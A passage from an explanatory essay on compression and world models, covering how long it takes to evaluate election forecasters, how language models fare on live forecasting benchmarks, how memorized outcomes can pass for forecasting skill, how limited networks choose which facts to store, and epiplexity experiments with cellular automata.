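In practice, a 500-bit model could never save enough bits to make up for its own length by predicting only the winners of presidential elections. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time saves 0.19 bits per election, so saving 500 bits would take about 2,600 elections, or more than 10,000 years. A model of elections has to save most of its bits by predicting vote shares, state results and other races.

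Even learning whether a forecaster is any good takes a long time. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections a forecaster needs to have a 95% chance of calling more winners correctly than a pundit who guesses by tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections. One who is right 75% of the time, as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, needs 24, or 96 years. One who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

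Comparing two good forecasters takes longer still. Grimmer and his co-authors imagine that one candidate has a true 89% chance in every election, and that an ideal forecaster always gives that probability. This forecaster needs 7 elections to reliably beat a coin-flipping pundit, but 647 to reliably beat a rival who always says 85%. The numbers differ so much because the ideal forecaster's code length is half a bit shorter per election than the pundit's, but only about a hundredth of a bit shorter than the rival's.

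State results help less than their number suggests, for the same reason that they compress so well. If a forecaster's errors in different states have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy after T elections with N states each is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single result. More states shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, fifty states are worth fewer than five independent ones, and dividing them into thousands of precincts could never get the number above five.

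Real errors are messier than this, so Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth, and measured how many elections it would take for that model to prove better than four others. Judged on probabilities for individual states, it took 14 to 22 elections. Judged on the average error in electoral votes, it took 39 elections against FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast and more than 1,000 against *The Economist*'s. These figures are probably too low, because politics never changes in the simulation.

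Scoring vote shares instead of winners should help, since shares carry more information, but four elections are still too few. In 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on polls were closer to the final vote than forecasts based on the economy and the record of the party in power. In 2016 and 2020 they were further away. Over all four elections, the two kinds of forecast had average errors of 0.9 and 1.0 points. Election forecasts may still be good, but we can't yet identify the good ones from their record of picking winners.

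### The same score before and after the goals

The number of bits needed to record a match result depends on what the reader already knows. Before Brazil played Norway in the last 16 of the 2026 World Cup, one of the language models that Ding and colleagues tested gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won 2–1. At those probabilities, recording Norway's win takes 2.3 bits.

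An exact score usually takes more bits to encode than a win, draw or loss. If two teams average 1.5 and 1.2 goals and the goals come independently, the score takes about 4.2 bits on average. But if a match report lists every goal and the team that scored it, a reader can work out the score by counting, so adding it takes almost no extra bits.

If the report begins with the score, the score costs its full 4.2 bits, and the goals that follow become cheaper because the reader knows how many each team scored. With an ideal predictor, the total is the same in either order:

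−log₂ P(score) − log₂ P(goals | score) = −log₂ P(goals) − log₂ P(score | goals)

A model of team strengths might save a text predictor a few tenths of a bit on the result in a match preview. In a report that lists the goals before the score, a rule for keeping count saves about 4.2 bits on that score. A 500-bit rule saves as many bits as it takes to state after about 120 reports, compared with well over a thousand matches for the model of team strengths. Even in a domain dominated by chance, some outcomes can therefore follow from a short rule if the text supplies the inputs.

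### How well language models forecast

Events after a language model's training data ends are a useful test of its process models, because it can't have memorized the results. Ding and colleagues ran four AI models as agents that searched the web about a day before each World Cup match and then gave probabilities. The scores below are the published figures converted to bits, again assuming the originals used natural logarithms.

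| Forecaster | Top pick correct | Bits per match |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 1.158 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 1.163 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 1.164 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 1.174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 1.183 |

The paper's main finding, that no agent beat the market, holds for the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), but Grok and Claude had very slightly shorter code lengths than the market. Neither ranking means much, because the best and worst forecasters differ by only about 2.5 bits over the whole tournament, roughly the code length of one upset.

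The agents' probabilities for the first-named team also had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four agents made the same top pick in 92% of matches. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, while Gemini mentioned them in only 12% but still gave probabilities close to the market's. Copying the odds may therefore not be the only explanation, since public information about the teams could lead to much the same probabilities.

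A second World Cup study, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026), supports this. It collected forecasts from seven language models with and without web search, and search improved the Brier score by only 0.023. The models' weights apparently already held most of the information they could use about the matches. This is plausible for team strengths, which change slowly.

Models that work without current information look weaker on questions about world events. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from prediction markets and generates the other half from databases. Its scale runs from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to Epoch AI. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) found that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions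 when they didn't see the market price. They scored 68.1 when given a price from ten days before the forecast date, but submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

The models may have lost more from missing news than from poor judgement. In half of the market questions, the price was within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which often means that events had nearly settled the answer. A model without the price or the news can't account for that in its forecast.

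Systems that add search and combine several models do much better. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026. Its later report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions.

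The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the two groups answered different questions, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI.

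Dominus instead tested whether any entry improved on the market price that the forecasters saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each does significantly better than the price if tested alone. The best entries may therefore add some information to the market price, but most would have scored better by copying it.

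Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in early 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a later gap of 0.26 points. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

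These gaps are easier to interpret in bits. Metaculus usually compares forecasters by multiplying the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities by 100. If the team scores use this scale, the gap fell from about 0.29 bits per question to 0.004. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, cites Metaculus for the claim that professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin", which doesn't fit the spring result.

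Four of the ten individual professionals in the summer tournament still beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, for the first time, and other AI systems finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

AI systems have had more trouble with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a commentary on the field, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such questions about a year earlier. Researchers who spoke to the blog's author thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, though they had no current measurements. Even a correct conditional forecast may reflect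 only a correlation, since the conditions that help one party win can also affect the stock market.

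## Outcomes that many documents repeat

The winner of an evenly matched election takes one bit to record, and no model of the voters can reduce that. But thousands of documents name the winner, and a predictor that hasn't stored the result needs another bit for each one. The break-even counts so far are for outcomes that appear only once. When an outcome is repeated, it can be worth storing even if no process model could have predicted it.

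### When to store an outcome

Suppose that an outcome takes s bits to predict and that k separate documents mention it. Without a stored copy, the mentions take ks bits in total. A stored copy takes s bits for the outcome and a bits for an address, which identifies the event it belongs to. After that, the mentions cost almost nothing. Storing the outcome therefore shortens the record when ks > a + s, or

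k > 1 + a/s

The documents have to be separate because a predictor can copy a second mention in the same document from the first.

An address of 20 bits picks out one event from about a million. With a = 20, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Outcome | Bits to predict (s) | Mentions at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, to a tenth of a point | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Exact football score | 4.2 | 5.8 |
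| Upset with a forecast chance of 10% | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Winner of a coin-flip election | 1 | 21 |
| Victory with a forecast chance of 93% | 0.10 | 192 |
| Outcome that the process model gives 99.3% | 0.01 | 2,001 |

Noise raises s, which makes a process model less useful and a table entry more useful. A reliable law lowers s and has the opposite effect. If a model can encode an outcome in 0.01 bits, about 2,000 documents have to mention that outcome before a separate table entry saves space.

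Most collections of text contain some outcomes that many documents repeat and others that few documents mention, so the shortest description usually combines a model with a table. Consider an invented corpus that reports the winners of 10,000 contests. A hundred famous contests appear in 1,000 documents each, and the other 9,900 appear in two documents each. A 500-bit process model reduces the average number of bits needed to record a winner from 1 to 0.8.

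| Description | Total bits |
|---|---|
| No model, no table | 119,800 |
| Process model only | 96,340 |
| Table of the 100 famous winners only | 21,900 |
| Process model and table | 18,420 |

The table saves most of the bits because famous contests account for most of the mentions. The model still saves several times as many bits as it takes to encode, by predicting the outcomes of obscure contests that aren't worth storing in the table.

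Addresses can take much less than 20 bits per fact, since several facts about the same event or person can share one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) count these bits for invented biographies, which they use to measure how much a network can store. If the biographies cover N people out of N₀ possible names, specifying which names occur takes about N log₂(N₀/N) bits. With 160 million possible names and a million people, that is about 7 bits per person. This one address covers the person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together take about 47 bits. The biographies also give the city where each person works. The employer determines this city, so even in this table of random facts, a rule listing the 263 employers' cities replaces a million separate entries.

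### Which facts a limited network stores

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe the training of a language model as the construction of a two-part code, with the network as the model. They start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest possible encoding of the data X for each limit c on the length of the model:

h(c) = min { −log₂ P(X|M) : K(M) ≤ c }

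When the limit on K(M), the model's Kolmogorov complexity, is low, the best model contains only the regularities that help with nearly every sentence, such as grammar. A higher limit leaves room for common facts, then rarer ones. Beyond that, the model can only store noise, such as which of several equivalent phrasings a writer happened to choose. Storing noise reduces the loss on the training text but not on new text.

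Nobody can compute this function, so Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified account of how text arises, which they call the syntax-knowledge model. Each sentence takes an item from a growing stock of knowledge and expresses it in a grammar of fixed size. The stock grows by a Pitman–Yor process, which statisticians explain with a restaurant. Each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. If the n-th customer arrives to find K occupied tables, the probabilities are

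- (Nₖ − d) / (n − 1 + b) for joining table k, where Nₖ customers already sit
- (b + dK) / (n − 1 + b) for starting a new table

The tables stand for facts and the customers for mentions, and b and d are constants. The more often a fact has been mentioned, the more likely it is to be mentioned again, and new facts keep appearing. In the long run, the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−1/d). If d is ½, the tenth most common fact gets a hundredth as many mentions as the most common one.

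These assumptions imply a bound on the avoidable part of the loss, the part above the entropy of the text. For N sentences, the grammar contributes about 1/N to the average per sentence and the facts about 1/N^(1−d), apart from constants and logarithms. If d = ½, a hundred times as much text divides the grammar term by 100 and the facts term by 10. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns grammar first and then facts, from the most common to the rarest.

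A second calculation asks what an ideal model would store if it had room for only C bits. If it spends mᵢ bits on fact i, each use of that fact costs Dᵢ(mᵢ) extra bits in the encoded text. The model has to minimize

Σ pᵢ Dᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C

where pᵢ is the frequency of the fact. Pan and colleagues assume that Dᵢ falls exponentially as mᵢ grows. The best allocation then spends bits on the common facts and none on facts below a certain frequency. The remaining avoidable loss is proportional to C^(1−1/d), so with d = ½ it halves whenever the capacity doubles.

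Limited capacity raises the threshold in the storage rule. With unlimited room, an entry is worth storing if it saves more bits than it occupies. In a full network, it has to save more per bit of storage than the entry it would replace. An entry for a coin-flip election occupies 21 bits and saves one bit per mention. If everything already in the network saves at least 10 bits for each bit it occupies, the election needs more than 210 mentions to be stored, instead of more than 21.

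To test these predictions, Pan and colleagues generated biographies of 400,000 invented people, with some people appearing far more often than others, and trained networks of 3.4 million to 253 million parameters on them. The smaller networks learned only the common people, and the larger ones also learned rarer people. A network with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the data. Extra passes don't help because they repeat every fact equally, so rare facts remain just as rare relative to common ones.

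Limited capacity could explain the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, at which 7.2 million parameters hold about 14 million bits. The biographies contain about 22 million bits if they are as varied as the ones in that study.

When everyone appeared equally often, accuracy instead stayed near zero until the networks reached a critical size, then rose sharply. The exception was the employer's city. Small networks had learned how often each city occurs but not who worked where, and they got the city right about 7% of the time because 7% of the entries were New York.

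Small networks learned low-entropy attributes such as a person's major first, which fits the storage rule less well. When outcomes are mentioned equally often, the rule never favours those that take fewer bits to store, and if each outcome needs its own address, it favours those that take more. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring accuracy instead of bits, because a few stored bits are a much larger share of what is needed to identify one of 100 majors than one of 67,200 birth dates.

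Adding new facts to a full network also made it lose some old ones. Full networks answered 89.9% of questions about the old facts correctly after learning new facts from questions and answers, and 94.5% after learning them from text in the original format. Half-full networks kept nearly all the old facts with either format.

The evidence from real text is less direct. Pan and colleagues trained networks on a collection of educational web pages and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure subjects. Small networks again failed on rare facts, and larger networks answered questions about rarer facts than the small ones could.

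The theory explains which facts a limited network keeps when frequency is the main difference between them. It treats the facts as independent, so no law can replace a group of table entries. The paper leaves reasoning and the composition of facts to future work. Its experiments therefore can't show whether a network would use a process model when one is available, which is the choice that matters for world models.

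### How many exposures a network needs

The storage rule assumes an ideal code that can write down an outcome exactly as soon as it becomes worthwhile. Networks learn more gradually. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments of 2024, networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit per parameter with 100 appearances. (A later estimate by Morris and colleagues, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites, is about 3.6 bits.)

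Other training data can make storage much less efficient. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A coin-flip election mentioned 100 times is well past the break-even count of 21, but a network might still fail to retain the result.

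Repetition helps a network learn an outcome partly because each training step changes the weights only slightly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into training data and tracked the probability that the network gave them. Each exposure raised the probability a little, and the gain gradually faded unless the fact appeared again. The paper also reports that networks recall a fact much better after seeing it in varied wording. A thousand documents that describe an election differently may therefore help a network recall the result more than a thousand copies of one news story would.

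*LMEnt* (2025) tested a network with a billion parameters every 20,000 steps of training. The network was better at recalling facts that appeared more often in its training data, but frequency alone didn't account for which facts it learned and which it forgot.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall in finished language models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked automatically whether the works existed and whether the details were right. For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

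quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters (evidently in billions), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Multiplying P by 10 has the same effect as multiplying S by about 1,600. The two variables explain 60% of the variation in quality.

S is only a rough measure of repetition, because a topic with more papers also has more facts to store. Citation counts better approximate how often a single work is mentioned. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. One would expect this if a larger network has room for facts that are repeated less often, though Smith and colleagues couldn't inspect or vary the training data.

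When recall fails, the models produce text that only looks like a reference. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The best-scoring model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

### Recall of dated events

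Stock prices are a good test of the storage rule because they are very hard to predict but many documents repeat them. Suppose a stock index is near 4,000 and its daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. A predictor given yesterday's closing value still needs about 14 bits to specify today's to a hundredth of a point. If the stored value needs a 20-bit address, storing it saves space once three documents contain it. A complete list in date order needs almost no addresses, so two documents are enough.

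Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether a version of GPT-4o with training data up to October 2023 had stored such figures. They gave it only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. For some dates, it gave the exact closing value of the S&P 500. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods, as one would expect if more documents contained those prices.

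The economic figures show the difference at the cutoff:

| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Monthly change in US payrolls | 0.00% (last ten years) | 97.4% |

Unemployment usually changes slowly, so a model of the economy could plausibly predict it to within a few tenths of a point, but such a model couldn't produce ten years of exact payroll figures from their dates alone. The larger the best process model's error, the stronger the evidence that an exact answer comes from memory.

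### How recall can pass for forecasting

A yes-or-no outcome provides much weaker evidence. If a language model names the winner of a past election, it may have remembered the result or predicted it from the polls. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that once a model has seen an outcome in training, its answer doesn't determine what it would have predicted without having seen it. Even a wrong answer doesn't show that the result is missing from the model's weights, because the model could be imitating a forecaster of the period.

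Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and to predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its training cutoff. After the training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%. The 40% appears to come from only five quarters, so it is a poor estimate of the model's skill, but 98% is clearly too high for a forecaster who knows nothing after 2010. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions.

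Hiding names and dates can also fail. After researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of an investor call, GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. For Apple's calls, it identified the company every time and the exact quarter 93.2% of the time.

Comparing named and anonymous versions is still useful if the comparison covers events before and after the model's training cutoff. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) made this comparison with AI agents that traded around companies' earnings announcements. On announcements before its cutoff, Gemini 3.5 Flash earned an average of 0.33% per announcement when it was given the company's name and 0.01% when it wasn't. On later announcements, the agent that was given names lost 0.26% per announcement, and its accuracy in predicting the direction of the price fell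 from 58% to 45%. Forecasting skill should have carried over to the later announcements, so memory is the better explanation of the earlier profit. The effect isn't universal, because in the paper's other test, on bad news, none of four models gained a clear advantage from names before its cutoff.

*MemTrial* (2026) reports a similar test, in which GPT-4.1 mini divided money among types of asset. Even with the dates hidden, the model did better than an equal split in the period before its training cutoff and worse afterwards. The market data may have revealed the dates, or the earlier period may have been easier.

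Researchers can also measure recall separately and check whether the forecasts depend on it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) first asks a model which way an outcome went, without supplying the news a forecaster would use. This gives a probability of recall for each event. A regression then tests whether the model's forecasts are more closely related to the outcomes when recall is more likely. If they are, memory accounts for part of the apparent skill. A negative result doesn't rule out memory, because another prompt might retrieve what the first one missed.

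The cleanest solution is to ask the models before anyone knows the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects their estimates of economic statistics before the official figures come out, and the live forecasting tests in the previous section do the same for other events. Such tests take longer and give smaller samples.

Memory can also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compared language models' forecasts with market prices and found that confident but false memories explained more of the disagreement than missing memories did. Such false memories also lengthen the code. A predictor with no record of a two-candidate election can give each candidate 50% and need one bit to encode the winner. If it misremembers the result and gives the real winner only 1%, it needs 6.6 bits every time a document mentions that winner.

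## Simple processes that are too costly to compute

A short law saves bits only for a predictor that can carry out the computation it requires. Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their prime factors is an extreme case. A program of a few lines can generate the list by picking two primes, multiplying them, and printing the product followed by the primes, smaller one first. Each product has only one pair of prime factors, so the factors should take no extra bits to encode once the product is known.

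A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a millisecond, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. A predictor that can't factor the product needs hundreds of bits to encode the first prime. It needs no more bits for the second, which it can get by dividing the product by the first.

If the list printed the primes first, the product would be free too. With an ideal predictor, the order of a text doesn't affect its total code length, as with the football score and the list of goals. With limited computation, it can. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove this for one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert and that give a different output for every input. If X is a random input and Y the output, then

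H(Y) + H(X|Y) > H(X) + H(Y|X)

Each H here is the average code length under the best polynomial-time model, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The gap grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist. Cryptography relies on assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

### Chaos uses up the starting condition

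Factoring is hard because the predictor has to run a process backwards. Chaotic processes are hard to predict even forwards, since small differences between starting states grow exponentially. Two states that begin δ₀ apart are about δ₀e^(λt) apart at time t, where λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. To predict the state at time t to within Δ, a predictor has to know the starting state to within Δe^(−λt). Measured in units of the system's size, that takes

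log₂(1/Δ) + λt / ln 2

bits. The first term is what the prediction itself is worth, and the second is the extra cost of chaos. A system with several unstable directions, along which differences grow, incurs this cost for each of them.

The Lorenz system, three short equations based on a model of heated air, has one unstable direction with λ ≈ 0.9. Each unit of time therefore adds about 1.3 bits to the precision needed in the starting condition. Predicting the state 100 time units ahead takes 130 extra bits, or 39 more decimal digits. The input length was a fixed amount I for a pendulum, but here it grows with the length of the record.

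A table that gives three coordinates to 10 bits each, once per time unit, takes 30 bits per reading, while the law still needs only about 1.3. A predictor that receives every reading needs roughly the same number of bits per reading as the law, because each new reading supplies the digits that the next one depends on. A predictor that sees only the first reading does much worse, because it starts with 10 bits per coordinate and has lost them in the unstable direction after about 8 time units. The missing digits usually have no pattern that could replace a measurement. Chibbaro and Vulpiani cite a theorem by the mathematician Per Martin-Löf that almost all infinite binary sequences are incompressible, and the same is true of the starting conditions these sequences express.

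To test what a network can learn in this situation, Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the first 10 bits of the Lorenz system's state about 33 time units ahead, from a starting state also given to 10 bits. Predicting that far ahead uses up 43 bits of precision in the starting state. The starting state barely helped, since a model trained without it reached nearly the same loss. But the model learned a reasonable approximation of the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, including how often it visits each part.

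That region follows from the equations, but finding it takes a lot of simulation. A description of the butterfly may take more bits than the equations, but at this range it is more useful to a predictor with little computing power. Physicists judge the equations for turbulent fluids similarly. Nobody can check a long simulation against one particular flow, but Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that the equations agree with experiments on short-term motion, long-term averages, the statistics of the fluctuations and the large structures in the flow.

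### A two-part code with a time limit

The two-part code has no term for running time, so it would credit a predictor with a law that takes longer than the age of the universe to run. Finzi and colleagues fix this by restricting the choice of model. For a random data set X of n bits, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any data set, and can also draw samples, within T(n) steps. The best of these programs is

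P* = the P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the data sets that the process might produce. This is the time-bounded two-part code. Its two parts each have a name:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the model that gives the shortest two-part code under the limit on computation.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the part of the data that looks random to an observer with that limit.

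For the 1,000 dropped balls, given their heights, the epiplexity would be about 500 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 3,000 bits, if T allows enough time to compute square roots. A string of n fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of n bits and almost no epiplexity, because the model only has to give every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

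The total of the two parts is never less than the ordinary entropy, and it is at most n plus a constant, because a program can always treat the data as coin tosses. Raising the time limit never increases the total, but it can move bits between the two parts in either direction, which matters for the experiments below.

The definition limits how long a program runs, but not how long it takes to find. A short, fast program counts even if no known method could discover it. Training a network is a way of searching for such a program, so the estimates that Finzi and colleagues make from trained networks include training time.

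### Why pseudorandom numbers look like noise

A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. Suppose it turns a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is only 256 bits, since the seed determines everything else. For a predictor limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity:

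n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

S ≤ c + nε

Here n is the length of the output, c is a constant, and ε is the most by which a fast test can do better than chance at telling the generator's output from true coin tosses. In a secure generator, ε shrinks so quickly as the seed gets longer that nε is negligible.

The proof turns any successful model into a way of breaking the generator. Suppose a fast model saves at least t bits on some strings, and so gives each of them a probability of at least 2^(t−n). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with a probability of at most 2^(−t). Checking whether the model saves t bits on a string is a fast test, so the probability of passing it is at most a small ε higher for a pseudorandom string than for a random one. Adding this up over all values of t gives an average saving of at most about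 one bit. Such a small saving can't make up for a long description, so the best model is about as short as the one for coin tosses.

Each output can be computed quickly from a short description, consisting of the generator and the seed. The predictor can't use this description because the program P has to be fixed before anyone draws the seed, and working back from the output to the seed could mean trying 2^256 possibilities. If one seed had produced all the data, the best program could contain that seed. With a fresh seed each time, the only way to save bits on an output is to store it, as with the result of a coin-flip election that many documents mention.

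### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule lists the new value for each pattern. A rule therefore takes 8 bits, so there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They then estimated both parts of the time-bounded code for 100 million tokens of such rows:

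| Rule | Progress of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Loss didn't fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Loss fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only move the row along by 48 places. Rule 30 scrambles the row. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel through the row and collide. The three rules are equivalent to a predictor with unlimited computation, since each takes 8 bits to specify and leaves no residual.

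Rule 30 takes little compute to run, though. Forty-eight steps on 64 cells take 3,072 lookups in a list of eight entries, which is less computation than even a small transformer does for one row. A short program with a loop would predict every row exactly and stay well within the time limit. So by the definition, rule 30 should have had almost no time-bounded entropy in this experiment.

The estimate came out high because Finzi and colleagues considered only transformers that had learned from examples to give the final row directly, without writing down the steps in between. They list the fixed architecture and training method as sources of error and expect such errors to be too small in most cases to change the results qualitatively, but for rule 30 the restriction determines the result. The experiment measures what such a network extracts from the data, which is the relevant quantity for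 claims about trained networks, but it doesn't show that the data would look random to every fast program.

A separate experiment with only eight steps of rule 30 supports this reading. Transformers learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as theory allows, but they always fell short of that limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one. Many researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to invert, so the difficulty here may lie in the process and not only in the network.

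### A model longer than the law

Finzi and colleagues also used Rule 54 to test what happens when a predictor has enough computation to run the law. They trained one group of transformers to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly. They trained another to write out the row at every fourth step, 16 rows in all, and counted the bits for the intermediate rows towards its code length.

Writing out the steps makes each prediction much simpler. After four steps, a cell depends on nine cells of the row four steps earlier, which can form 512 patterns. After 64 steps, it can depend on the whole starting row, which can take 2^64 forms.

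With little computation, the networks that predicted the last row directly had the shorter total, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the steps had the shorter total, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped abruptly. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

According to Finzi and colleagues, the step-by-step networks probably learned the exact rule once they could apply it enough times. The direct networks would have had to rely on regularities among the travelling patterns, such as how fast each kind moves and what happens when two collide. Finzi and colleagues infer this from the code lengths and don't report inspecting the networks' weights. The inference fits the results well, because a catalogue of patterns takes more bits than an 8-bit rule, which explains why epiplexity rose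 before it fell.

They expect the same in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with equally simple rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules produce blocks that never change, oscillators, and gliders that move across the grid. A predictor that doesn't have enough compute to simulate every step can still do well by identifying these objects, tracking their motion and using the known results of their collisions. Its model is longer than the rules, and a larger grid makes more kinds of object worth including.

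This suggests a definition of emergence. Suppose two observers need models of about the same length to predict one step of a process, but one has much less computing time than the other. The process is emergent if the observer with less time needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they offer the rule 54 experiment as evidence that some process does.

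Chess is a more familiar example. The rules take a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, if it had an astronomical amount of time. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, uses tens of millions of parameters in place of that impractical search. Whatever those parameters hold came from the rules and a great deal of computation.

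A predictor with limited computation may therefore do best with a model that is longer than the true process and made of different parts. Weather forecasters make the same compromise when they use equations that leave out fast waves. If a network trained on the output of a simple process contains a catalogue of gliders, the catalogue may be the shortest description the network can use within its limits, so finding it doesn't necessarily mean the network failed to model the process.

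Finzi and colleagues expect observers with more computation to keep finding more structure in natural data, without the best model suddenly shrinking to a short law. A simulation of basic physics might in principle be a shorter model of everything people write about, but no physical observer could run it.

### Inferring what the generator already knew

In a 2019 talk, Ilya Sutskever described a murder mystery whose text eventually names the criminal. He argued that a model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues observe that the author may never have done that work, since an author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, whereas the predictor has to infer the murderer from the clues.

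Encoding the culprit's name takes 2.6 bits if six suspects are equally likely, but only 0.15 bits for a reader who has become 90% sure of the right one. This reduction is small, and a network could achieve it without working through the clues. It might have stored the ending of a famous novel from its reviews, or learned that authors rarely choose the most obvious suspect. Sutskever's "must" is therefore too strong, although a network would have little besides the clues to use if a book had no reviews and broke with convention.

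Finzi and colleagues built two simpler versions of the problem, in which they controlled what was hidden. In the first, they ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells. The network's input was the starting row without its first h cells, where h ranged from 0 to 5, and its target was the final row. The data was easy to generate by running the rule and deleting a few cells.

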